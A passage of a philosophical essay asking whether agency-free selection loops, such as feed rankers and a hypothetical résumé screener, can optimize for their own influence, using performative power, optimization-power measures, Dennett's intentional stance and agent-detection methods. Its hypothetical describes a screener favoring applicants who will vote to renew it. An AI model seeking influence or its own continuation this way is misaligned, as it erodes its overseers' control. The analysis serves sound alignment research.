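# Can a selection loop without agency optimize for its own influence?

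## Ranking and screening loops, and three claims about their influence

A selection loop is a process that chooses among candidates and whose results shape later choices or the chooser itself. On social media, a feed ranker puts some posts above others, people click on what appears near the top, and those clicks become training data for the ranker's next update. In hiring, screening software passes some applicants and rejects others, and the firm later judges the software by the people it hired. Either system can come to handle more posts or more jobs partly because of its earlier choices.

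People disagree about whether such a loop can optimize for its own influence when no part of it plans to gain any. The answer depends on what optimizing requires. Some think it is enough for a process to reliably reach an outcome. Others attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does, as in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". A stricter view, from work on causality and agency, is that the system must change its behavior when the effects of that behavior change. A biologist might instead look for a history of selection that explains why the system has the effects it has. The deflationary answer is that the loop only has effects, and the goals belong to the people who build, buy and run it.

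### What ranking and screening systems do

A ranking system puts items in order. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, describes three stages in a typical recommender. Candidate generation narrows the platform's items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest one user. Ranking scores each of these by how engaging that user will probably find it. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. For example, if the top-scoring posts all come from one creator, the system may mix in posts by other creators.

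LinkedIn's feed works in a similar way. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that the model estimates how likely a member is to linger on each candidate post, and how likely to like it, comment on it or share it. The system weights each estimate, combines them into one score, sorts the posts by that score and then applies some business rules.

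A screening system decides whether to accept or reject each candidate. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the usual pipeline. An employer wants to know some outcome $Y$, such as how well an applicant will do the job, but cannot know it when making the decision. A model trained on past cases uses the applicant's known characteristics to make a prediction $\hat{y}$. The simplest decision rule accepts the applicant if $\hat{y}$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and rejects them otherwise. Baumann notes that such software already scans résumés and draws up shortlists for human recruiters to review.

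The difference between ordering applications and deciding on them matters to lawyers and applicants. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a deployed CV sorter, argues for using software to order applications but against automating rejections. A single opening for an assistant professor can draw well over a hundred applications. Readers usually take them alphabetically or in order of arrival, so they are tired by the time they reach some strong candidates. But if tiredness makes that much difference, a tool that only sorts applications also affects who gets the job. Leaving the final decision to a person reduces a system's influence but does not remove it.

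### The inner loop and the outer loop

A system like this can be part of two loops. In the inner loop, one system is retrained on data that its own decisions helped produce. LinkedIn's earlier ranking model was first trained on three weeks of feed data and then updated daily with new data, and its successor is trained the same way. The training examples are posts that appeared in members' feeds and what members did in response, so a post ranked too low for anyone to see produces no example.

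Hiring has the same gap, though its data arrive more slowly. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls the pattern an "ML model feedback loop" and gives hiring as a typical case, since the algorithm gets information about skills only from the people the firm hired. Under the paper's definition, the loop exists when a case's entry into the training data depends on the decision. A firm that could record the later performance of every applicant, including those it rejected, would keep accumulating data without this kind of loop, but firms cannot do that. Researchers meet the same obstacle, which *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes as a "selective labels" problem: the data cover the demographics of all applicants, but show hiring and offer outcomes only for those who got an interview. A screener that wrongly rejects a certain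 sort of person may therefore never receive the evidence that would correct it.

The outer loop is the choice among versions of a system, made by testing, buying, renewing or retiring them. LinkedIn used A/B tests, giving different groups of members different versions and comparing the results. The new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and the volume of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, and LinkedIn replaced the old one with it for most of the feed's traffic. Time spent is closely related to influence, because a ranker that keeps people on the feed longer orders more of what they read, but the two are not the same. In hiring, the outer loop consists mostly of firms renewing contracts or letting them lapse.

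The terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" come from machine learning, where they have a narrower meaning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), the inner loop trains a single learner, and the outer loop compares several learners to find which ways of learning do best. In the version the paper studies most, the outer loop periodically overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth. A purchasing department does something similar when it drops one product and extends the contract of another.

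### Influence, held and exercised

Influence is how far a system's outputs determine outcomes. Two useful measures are the share of decisions the system settles and how much it could change what people do. These measures can differ because potential influence can go unused.

Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, points out that someone can have power without exercising it. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, defines power as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and says that A has power over B if and only if A *can* exercise it. Similarly, a system holds influence over whatever its outputs could change, and exercises that influence when they do change something. If a search engine could push a shop off the first page but never has, it holds influence over that shop without having exercised it.

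Having influence takes more than a run of favorable outcomes. Menge gives the example of a boss who can get employees to work late only when the employees happen to be in a generous mood. It would be odd to credit that boss with power, and just as odd to credit a screener with influence if its recommendations go through only when the recruiter already agrees with them. Menge also recounts a dispute over whether influence over one kind of issue implies influence over another. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that it does not, while Steven Lukes thought it gave at least some reason to expect it. Dahl's view is safer for measurement, because measuring a screener's influence over hiring engineers does not establish its influence over promotions.

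Lazar argues that when an algorithmic intermediary exercises power over people, this generally just means that it enables its designers or operators to do so, though he allows for exceptions. "The screener's influence" can likewise be read as shorthand for the influence the screener gives its designers or operators, and the phrase does not imply that the screener has aims.

For influence held there is a formal measure. It grew out of research on performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data it is later judged on, a field that Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, survey. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in users' behavior that the firm could cause by acting differently:

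$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

$U$ is the set of users, and $z(u)$ is whatever data we choose to track about user $u$, such as minutes spent on a certain kind of video. $F$ is the set of actions the firm could take, such as the rankers it could deploy. $z_f(u)$ is what the user's data would be if the firm took action $f$, and "dist" measures how far $z_f(u)$ is from $z(u)$. The $E$ averages over chance, and the "sup" takes the largest effect over all actions in $F$.

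Suppose a video site has two alternatives to its current ranker. Switching to one would change the time each viewer spends on political videos by an average of 10 minutes a day, and switching to the other would change it by 25. The site's performative power over that viewing time is 25 minutes a day. This measure ignores direction, so half the viewers could be watching 25 minutes more and the other half 25 minutes less.

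Applying the formula requires no theory of the market or knowledge of what the firm is trying to achieve, but someone must choose $U$, $F$, $z$ and the distance, and the result depends on those choices. Hardt and colleagues apply it to content creators as well as viewers by letting $z$ stand for features of the creators' videos, such as length, that they might change to rank higher. Because the definition takes the largest effect, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound. They get one such bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which showing an advertisement in the first slot rather than the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average.

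*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the wider field, notes that the measure can be applied to what a platform could cause or to the effect of something it has already done. Its worked example is a shopping-comparison site that depends on Google. Suppose 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two results. Experiments found that consistent down-ranking could distort traffic to the top result by as much as 66%, which the review reduces by a fifth to allow for the second position. Google could then sway roughly 30% of the site's search referrals (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The referral figures are hypothetical, but the calculation shows that a platform needs both a large market share and tight control over its users to have large power.

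Performative power also affects what the two loops can reward. Hardt and colleagues contrast training on historical data, which takes people's behavior as given, with choosing a model through experiments such as A/B tests, which measure how people behave once the model is live. Experiments can therefore favor a model because it makes its users more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the model trained on past data does worse than the best available one by at most $4LP$, where $P$ is performative power and $L$ is how sharply the model's loss changes when the data change. A firm with almost no power over its users can therefore gain almost nothing by steering them, whichever way it picks its models.

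### A hypothetical résumé screener

A made-up example helps distinguish the possibilities. A group of firms uses a résumé screener. The screener settles 20 of every 100 hires, meaning that the firms act on its result and nobody reconsiders the decision. People settle the other 80. The screener has three versions. A handles 50% of its decisions, B 30% and C 20%, so A settles ten of the 20 hires, B six and C four.

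In the inner loop, the vendor retrains the screener once a year on records of whom the firms hired and who stayed. As part of the outer loop, some of the people hired through the screener become managers and later vote on whether to renew it. After a year, the screener determines 23.2 of every 100 hires, up 16%.

The 20 and the 23.2 measure influence exercised, by counting verdicts that took effect. They do not show how many of those verdicts differ from what a recruiter would have decided anyway, or what the screener could do under other settings. If the vendor could double the weight on university degrees and the firms would accept the change, the screener has influence that the 23.2 does not include.

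The loop is agency-free if no component represents gaining influence as an aim and plans for it. This excludes a model that forecasts the renewal vote and picks applicants who will vote yes, a vendor's employee who sets the training target with that vote in mind, and managers who scheme to get the tool into more departments. It still allows ordinary aims. Managers may vote for the screener because they like their colleagues, and the training procedure may minimize prediction error as far as possible.

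Real loops often fail this test once the people involved are counted as part of the loop. Hertel and colleagues write that better prediction drives growth for LinkedIn's feed and its wider business, so someone at LinkedIn presumably plans for growth, and growth of a feed is close to influence. Taken alone, the ranker and its daily update have no component that does such planning in the published description. Whether a loop counts as agency-free can therefore depend on where its boundary is drawn. The screener example excludes the vendor's ambitions by stipulation.

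### The growth, selection and adaptation claims

"The screener optimizes for its own influence" could mean at least three things.

The growth claim is that the system's influence rises as a result of its own operation. The move from 20 to 23.2 is evidence for this but does not prove it. If the firms expanded a department that already used the screener, the screener's share would rise for reasons unrelated to its past choices. The claim is true if, for example, managers hired through the screener vote to renew it and send it more openings, and the share would have stayed near 20 without them. These managers don't need to care about the screener's share, and may just think well of a process that once picked them.

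The selection claim is that versions or decision rules persist *because* they raise the system's influence. If version A passes more applicants who become managers and favor renewal, firms that use A renew more often, and A's rule persists for that reason. This requires that versions differ, that the difference affects influence, and that renewals depend on that effect, but it does not require foresight.

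Krueger and colleagues ran a parallel experiment using a prediction task in which a bad guess now makes later targets easier to predict. Learners under ordinary training did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that replaced unsuccessful learners with copies of successful ones, the bad guesses could become common, though performance was still measured by prediction error. In their terms, the outer loop revealed an incentive that was already present, because the behavior would have improved performance all along. The result shows that copying what scores well can favor an unplanned side effect, but it concerns influence over the data in a toy problem and does not show that firms' renewal decisions work the same way.

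The adaptation claim is the stronger claim that if one route to influence is closed, the loop comes to use another. If it is true, and the firms bar anyone hired through the screener from voting on its renewal, the share would start to climb by another route after a setback. For example, one retrained version might happen to pass more people who become recruiters, those recruiters might run more vacancies through the screener, and the firms might keep that version. Here too, variation among versions and the firms' habit of keeping some of them could produce the change without a plan. But nothing guarantees it, because a version that opens another route has to be among those on offer, and it has to work before the firms give up on the product.

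Growth does not imply selection. If every version grows by 16%, A goes from 10 hires to 11.6, B from 6 to 6.96 and C from 4 to 4.64. The total rises to 23.2, but the versions still handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the decisions. Even if A had gained share, that would not establish the selection claim, because firms might have kept A for being cheaper. The selection claim can also be true without growth. If a rival product is taking customers from every version, A may last longest because of the managers it brought in, even as the screener's total falls.

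Growth does not imply adaptation either. The managers' vote may be this screener's only route to growth. If so, barring those managers from voting would cause the share to stop rising or slide back toward 20, and no retrained version would ever make up the loss. A screener with a second route available could have produced exactly the same first-year figures, so telling the two apart would require closing the first route and observing the following years of retraining and renewal.

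## The view that reliably reaching an outcome is enough

On one view, a process optimizes for an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about. How the process works inside doesn't matter, so no part of it needs to have a plan.

The first argument for this view is that people can recognize optimization without seeing how it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict any of the turns. Many things without plans are predictable in the same way. Nobody can say where a tree's next branch will sprout, but the tree will still grow to about its full height if someone cuts off several branches. Natural selection has no foresight either, and it produced eyes and wings. A definition of optimization that required a planner would exclude both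 trees and natural selection. It would also be hard to apply to a large firm or a market, where outsiders see little besides the results. And for an applicant whom the screener rejects, it hardly matters whether the screener came to handle that job through a scheme or through habit.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this idea into a number. Start by ranking the possible outcomes by whatever the process supposedly favors. Then find how probable it would be, with no optimization going on, to get an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the optimization power of the outcome $x$, in bits:

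$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

If all outcomes are equally likely, the probability is the fraction of them that are at least as good as the one reached. MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4. The score is 2 bits because each bit represents a halving of the probability.

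For the résumé screener, we can rank years by how many of every 100 hires the screener decided, which was actually 23.2. To see how unusual that is, suppose we simulate the year 64 times, tossing a coin to decide whether each firm renews its contract. Only one of the 64 simulated years reaches 23.2, so the probability is 1/64 and the actual year scores 6 bits. If every contract instead renews automatically, the screener loses no customers in the simulation and 32 of the 64 years reach 23.2, so the same actual year scores 1 bit.

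The first figure is also uncertain because there were so few simulations. If two of the coin-toss years had reached 23.2, the score would have been 5 bits, and if none had, the formula would have given no finite number.

A score of 6 bits also doesn't show by itself that anything was optimizing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the measure to a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing is going on. It leaves out how likely the result would be if something were. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. Likewise, if loyal managers would normally push the screener's share to 40 or more, a year that ends at 23.2 is poor evidence that the managers were loyal.

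### What could justify an ordering or a baseline

Any year looks optimized if someone chooses how to rank the outcomes afterwards. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, notes that one could always argue that a system was optimizing for exactly what it did. If the ranking puts the precise events of the screener's year at the top, that year gets the highest score the measure allows.

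Yudkowsky's safeguard is that a claim about a process's target and power should shorten the description of future events by more than the length of the claim itself. So anyone who thinks the loop favors a larger share for the screener should state that ranking of outcomes in advance and use it to predict later years. A reader commenting on a later post about optimization suggests that the goal should also be simple to state. The screener's share of hires is simple to state, and nobody chose it to fit the results, since it is the quantity in dispute.

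Ranking the years by a different outcome can change the score. Suppose we rank them by how satisfied firms were with the people they hired, and 48 of the 64 coin-toss years do at least as well as the actual one. The year then scores about 0.4 bits for satisfaction and 6 for influence. But both scores could be high, because satisfied firms send the screener more openings, and nobody could then tell from the scores alone which had driven the other. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* allows the ranking to be called a "preference" ordering, but cautions about what that word implies about the system.

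A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. A year at 23.2 and a year at 60 both score 6 bits if exactly one of the 64 simulated years does at least as well. Researchers have tried to replace the ranking with numerical values, with limited success. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to MacDermott's post, lists six conditions that such a measure should meet, including that it is zero when the expected value hasn't changed. It then proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected value in different units. Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, proposed dropping one condition and measuring optimization by the smallest change to the default situation that would have produced a result at least as good.

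That proposal also needs a default, or baseline, which is the harder choice. MacDermott describes it as what we would expect if we did nothing or took some standard action. One commenter on his post replied that finding the right default is the whole problem. The score depends heavily on what the surroundings already make likely. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

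Abram Demski, another researcher on agents, makes a related objection in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures*. The baseline for the ride to the airport is a friend who turns at random. To construct it, Yudkowsky has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else he knows about the city, so he must already know where the agent is. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking an agent someone has already found than for finding one.

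The screener's case is a little easier because the growth claim is that the screener's own operation caused the rise. The baseline should therefore remove the effects of that operation and leave the rest of the year alone. Coin-toss renewals remove too much, because firms may renew when the product is cheap or switching is a nuisance, and against a coin toss those reasons also count toward the 6 bits. Automatic renewals remove too little, because they leave the managers' votes with nothing to decide. A better simulation would keep each firm's openings, prices and usual reasons for renewing, but give the votes of managers hired through the screener to managers hired by people. If 23.2 was still a rare result, the difference would be due to the screener's influence on who votes.

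### Flint's optimizing system

Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment, defines optimization by stability instead of improbability. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly making small corrections to a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program corrects the new number instead and still arrives at about 1.414. Similarly, if somebody removes a wall overnight, a team of builders puts it back the next day. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one ball while they are all in motion, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

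Flint applies the term to the whole system and does not assume that some part of it does the optimizing. Some systems have an obvious part that does, such as a robot that moves a vase. A tree has no such part, since its DNA does nothing without the cells around it and the cells depend on the rest of the tree. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

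For Flint, the thing that might optimize is the whole loop, including the software, the vendor's retraining, the firms and the managers who vote. "The loop optimizes for the screener's influence" could be true even if "the screener optimizes for its influence" has no clear meaning. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) is more hopeful about locating the optimization within a system. Altair suggests changing parts of the system and rerunning it to see which changes stop the optimization, but accepts that optimization is sometimes spread throughout, as with life on Earth, which would eventually grow back over any square mile that someone cleared. If the vendor replaced the screener's model with a random sorter, and the people hired that way still voted to renew, the growth in the screener's influence would not depend on anything the model had learned.

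Under Flint's definition, the target set could be every state in which the screener decides at least 23 of every 100 hires. The move from 20 to 23.2 is only one path from one starting point, so it can't establish a basin of attraction. A better test would be to disturb the loop and see whether it recovers. Suppose one firm's budget cuts bring the share down to 18. If growth resumes at 16% a year, the share reaches 20.9 after one year and 24.2 after two, back in the target set. If the share stays at 18, the loop had no tendency to return.

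The figure of 23 is arbitrary, though, because it only reflects where the first year happened to end. At 16% a year the screener would decide every hire within eleven years, so growth must eventually slow. The level where the share stops rising, and to which it returns after a setback, would be a less arbitrary target.

### The ball and the bottle cap

A ball rolling into a valley meets Flint's definition. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and a push along the way doesn't change where it ends up. The ball can also score well on Yudkowsky's measure. If we divide the valley into 64 equal patches, rank them by height, and use a baseline in which the ball is equally likely to be in any patch, a ball in the lowest patch scores 6 bits, the same as the screener did with coin-toss renewals. If the baseline includes gravity, the score drops to zero, because the ball was certain to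 end up there.

If the ball is an optimizer, then calling the screener's loop one doesn't tell us much. Yudkowsky has a further rule that would exclude the ball, which is that we should describe something as optimizing only when this improves on any plainer description. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say that without attributing a goal to the coin, and we can likewise just say that the ball rolls downhill. But the rule depends on how much the observer understands. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could describe people mechanically as well, and would then have no need to think of them as pursuing goals. *Defining optimization* instead accepts that systems like the ball optimize, and adds that agents are the more interesting kind.

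The bottle cap is a problem for definitions of optimization based on the difference a thing makes. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan considers the idea that a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap keeps far more water in a bottle than no cap would, so by this standard it optimizes for keeping the water in. Filan disagrees because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to do this. He grants that Yudkowsky's rule about plainer descriptions excludes the cap, but he is reluctant to rely on it because an optimizer could be imperfect in complicated ways and still be easy to predict from its code.

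His other example, his liver, is harder to dismiss. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it's hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him with more money. It still seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. He concludes that a good definition of an optimizer should look at how a system works inside, ideally so that people could recognize an optimizer before running it.

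The difference test works especially badly for a thing's *own* influence. A screener that doesn't exist determines no hires, so every screener in use has more influence than it would if it were absent. The comparison has to be with the same product under different conditions.

The test can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go and choosing his moves carefully. Unknown to him, a master stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, yet he is plainly trying to win. Similarly, suppose the screener's managers vote to renew, but the purchasing departments would have renewed anyway because no rival product was available. The votes still renewed the contracts, even though the share would have been the same without them.

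Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a drop that gets out. A screener on a long contract could also keep its influence without any tendency to regain what it loses. Its share holds at 20 because the firms can't leave, but if one of them goes bankrupt, the lost hires never return.

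### Retargetability, default behavior and degrees

Defenders of the view have a few ways to separate the loop from the ball. Flint suggests checking whether a very small change would give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else, whereas someone would have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle in a new place. The screener's loop looks more like the robot. If the firms changed one rule and renewed according to how long new hires stay, they might end up after several rounds with versions that pick people who stay. But this shows only that the loop can favor different things under different rules, not whether it favored influence under the original one.

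Altair suggests comparing what a system did with what systems of its kind do by default. He averages how far they move up the ranking from many starting points, then counts only how far one case exceeds that average. A ball released from a typical spot gets no credit, because other balls also roll down. The screener would also get none if every hiring product grew by 16% that year. Altair hopes the comparison will help with bottle caps, but a commenter on his draft doubts that it captures why a cap isn't an optimizer. The commenter thinks the reason is that a cap stops holding the water in when its surroundings change.

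That objection fits Flint's preferred answer, that optimization comes in degrees. The ball recovers from a push but stops at a barrier. A robot trying to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. The ball and robot together are a stronger optimizing system because they can overcome more kinds of interference. A commenter on Filan's post makes the same point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap, which would stay on the bottle in conditions that would easily remove an ordinary one.

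This is the best reply because it lets the ball count as an optimizer without treating it as the equal of a builder or a missile. It also makes the word "optimizes" less informative. If a ball qualifies, anyone who says that the screener's loop optimizes for influence still has to say which disturbances the loop recovers from. A loop that regains lost customers but can't recover from a price rise is closer to the ball than to the robot.

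### Selection or control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that people use "optimization" for two things. A selection process tries out candidates, gets feedback on how good they are, and looks for better ones. A filter does this once, and natural selection does it repeatedly. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't make several flights and keep the best, so it uses its sensors to steer the one it has.

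This difference makes optimization power harder to measure objectively in a control process than in a selection process. A selection process has actual candidates, so we can compare the one it selected with one picked at random. A control process follows only one path, so someone has to decide what the alternatives would have been.

Firms are selecting when they keep some versions of the screener and drop others. A random choice among three versions would pick the most influential one with probability 1 in 3, so picking it amounts to about 1.6 bits. Calculating this doesn't require imagining a year of renewals decided by coin toss. The result can't be compared with the earlier 6 bits, because it is based on versions rather than years. The vendor's retraining is also selection, since it searches among possible settings of the model, but it judges them by prediction error, not by the screener's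 share.

The classification isn't entirely clear-cut, because firms make real hires with every version while comparing them. Demski classifies a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds as control, because every pull wins or loses real money. But he counts natural selection as selection, even though every trial has real consequences for living things, and he admits that he has no exact dividing line between the two. The firms' choice seems closer to natural selection, since several versions are in use at once and the more successful ones spread.

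The screener's overall share rose from 20 to 23.2 along a single path, but the loop would control it only if some part of the loop registered the share and responded when it changed, as a thermostat does with temperature. Nothing in the example does this. The managers vote for a product they like and may not know how many hires it decides. So the loop is a selection process, and the example gives no reason to think that it also controls its own influence. *Control vs Selection*, a later and openly tentative post, gives some precedent for applying these terms to processes made up of many people, since it uses them for civilization as a whole.

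### Which claims outcomes can support

With the right baseline, outcomes can establish the growth claim even if nobody knows what the managers were thinking or how the model works. If the screener's share regularly rises more than it does in comparable years when the people it picked have no say in renewals, its own operation is raising its influence.

The selection claim requires more than reliably reaching an outcome. The final shares, the score in bits and even the recovery after a setback could be the same whether firms kept version A because of its managers' votes or because of its lower price.

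Whether recovery supports the adaptation claim depends on the disturbance. A loop that wins back a lost contract may do so through the same managers' votes as before, which isn't adaptation. Flint's definition allows blocking those votes as a test but doesn't require a system to pass it, since a system can recover from some disturbances and not others. By this view's standard, then, a loop could optimize for its own influence and still stop permanently when the firms barred a few managers from voting.

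## The view that a goal is warranted when it predicts behavior

Under Dennett's intentional stance, attributing a goal to a system is justified by how much it helps predict the system's behavior. Suppose someone can predict the résumé screener's shortlists well by assuming it wants more influence, and no simpler method works as well. On this view the screener has that goal, even if nobody can find it anywhere in the software. Whether the goal helps predict the loop's steps matters more than where the loop ends up.

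### Three ways to predict what a system will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting a system's behavior. From the physical stance, we find out what the system consists of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what happens to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to return to the physical stance.

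When we take the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on them. Chess players do this with their opponents. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most moves, even when it doesn't single one out.

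All three strategies apply to the screener. From the physical stance, we would have to predict its shortlists from the currents in a data center, which nobody would try. From the design stance, we predict that it will pass the applicants its model rates most likely to stay, because the vendor trained it on records of who stayed. From the intentional stance, we ask what a rational agent would do if it wanted, for example, to decide more hires.

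Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and extensively. Nobody has to find these beliefs and desires inside the system first. Once the stance works, he says, we try to interpret some of the system's internal states as representations, and they count as representations because of their role in regulating behavior.

If we could predict the screener's shortlists well enough by assuming that it aims to gain influence, Dennett's approach would lead us to interpret some of its internal states as representing its influence. The screener would then no longer clearly be agency-free, even though its code had not changed.

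### What the goal has to add

Almost anything's behavior fits some goal. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from. We could say it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He rejects this description because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict Wall Street particle by particle, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. Perhaps, then, our beliefs exist only for observers who can't do this. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, many different finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see that these are all ways of placing the same order would miss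 a real pattern.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) returns to the question of what makes such things real. He compares a center of gravity with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are abstract points, but only the center of gravity is useful in science. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) traces Dennett's idea of a pattern to data compression. On this account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list.

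*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, under which attributing a goal is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. This would exclude the thermostat, which Dennett is willing to credit with a few simple beliefs. A single mechanical explanation already covers the thermostat's behavior, so there is nothing left for a desire for warmth to unify.

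For the screener, the goal has to add something to the training objective, which is to predict who will stay. Most of the time the two lead to the same predictions. People have to stay at a firm to become managers there, so a screener that wanted managers' votes would mostly pass people who are likely to stay. They differ in three kinds of case:

- Two applicants are equally likely to stay, but one is more likely to become a manager. The training objective gives no reason to prefer either, whereas a desire for influence favors the future manager.
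- One applicant is slightly more likely to stay but is applying for a job that never leads to a vote on the screener. The training objective favors this applicant, and a desire for influence may favor someone else.
- The firms transfer the vote from managers to recruiters. If the screener has some way to learn of this, a desire for influence predicts that it will start to favor future recruiters. The training objective predicts no such change, because the records of who stayed are the same as before.

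If the screener follows its training objective in all three versions, saying "it wants more influence" adds no predictive power, just like saying the lectern wishes to stay put. The example as described gives no reason to expect otherwise. Version A could still favor future managers even among applicants who are equally likely to stay. A desire for influence would then predict something that the objective doesn't, but a simpler explanation might too. Perhaps, in A's training data, people with management experience tended to stay, and A learned to give that experience too much weight.

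### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with some degree of competence. If we start out thinking the two equally likely, then after watching a system for a while the probability that it is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

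$M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed behavior, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device descriptions. A description that would have fitted almost any behavior gains little support from the one observed, because its probability is spread over all the behaviors it would have fitted.

Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The devices choose each move by looking up the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows more than $10^{14}$ different rules. Each agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest route to it. The agent description is favored by about 900 to 1 when the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, and it is still favored when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would be enough.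 When the triangle follows the walls, the device description is strongly favored because a simple rule about turning explains the whole path, even though an observer might say that the triangle is trying to avoid the walls.

Two of the results depend heavily on which descriptions are compared. In one run the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then turns toward the green one. It counts as an agent if agents can change their goals, and as a device if they can't. In another run the triangle moves at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gives a 92% probability that it is a device. Neither description predicts the random moves well, so "device" here means only that the agent description did slightly worse.

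We can apply the method to version A. Suppose it makes 20 choices between two shortlists with the same predicted retention. One shortlist contains more future managers and will raise the screener's use, while the other is neutral. A picks the use-raising shortlist 16 times. A device that chooses by coin toss gives this exact sequence a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. For an agent that wants more use but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, the formula from Orseau and colleagues gives

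$$\frac{1}{20+1}\binom{20}{16}^{-1} = \frac{1}{21 \times 4845} = \frac{1}{101{,}745}$$

The agent description did about ten times better, so the probability that A is an agent is about 91%.

The coin-tossing device could be replaced with one that prefers management experience and also makes mistakes at an unknown rate. If the use-raising shortlist is always the one with more management experience, the sequence is exactly as probable under this device as under the agent, and the result falls to 50%. Another thousand choices of the same kind would not change it. Only choices where the shortlist with more management experience is not the one that raises use could distinguish the device from the agent, such as when an experienced manager applies for a job with no vote.

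Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance, which is the stance that matters most for the screener. A system that pursues accurate predictions also has a goal, so it could count as an agent without wanting any influence. The probability that the screener is an agent of some kind is therefore not enough to determine its goal. Orseau and colleagues also acknowledge that this probability is subjective, since it depends on what the observer knows and which descriptions the observer considers likely beforehand. For instance, if the observer treats descriptions that need more computing time as less likely, almost everything may look like an agent, because the time that agent descriptions need for planning isn't counted. They suggest adding a penalty to the agent descriptions to compensate.

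### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better than chance a candidate goal predicts a system's decisions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{*} \in \Pi_U} E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

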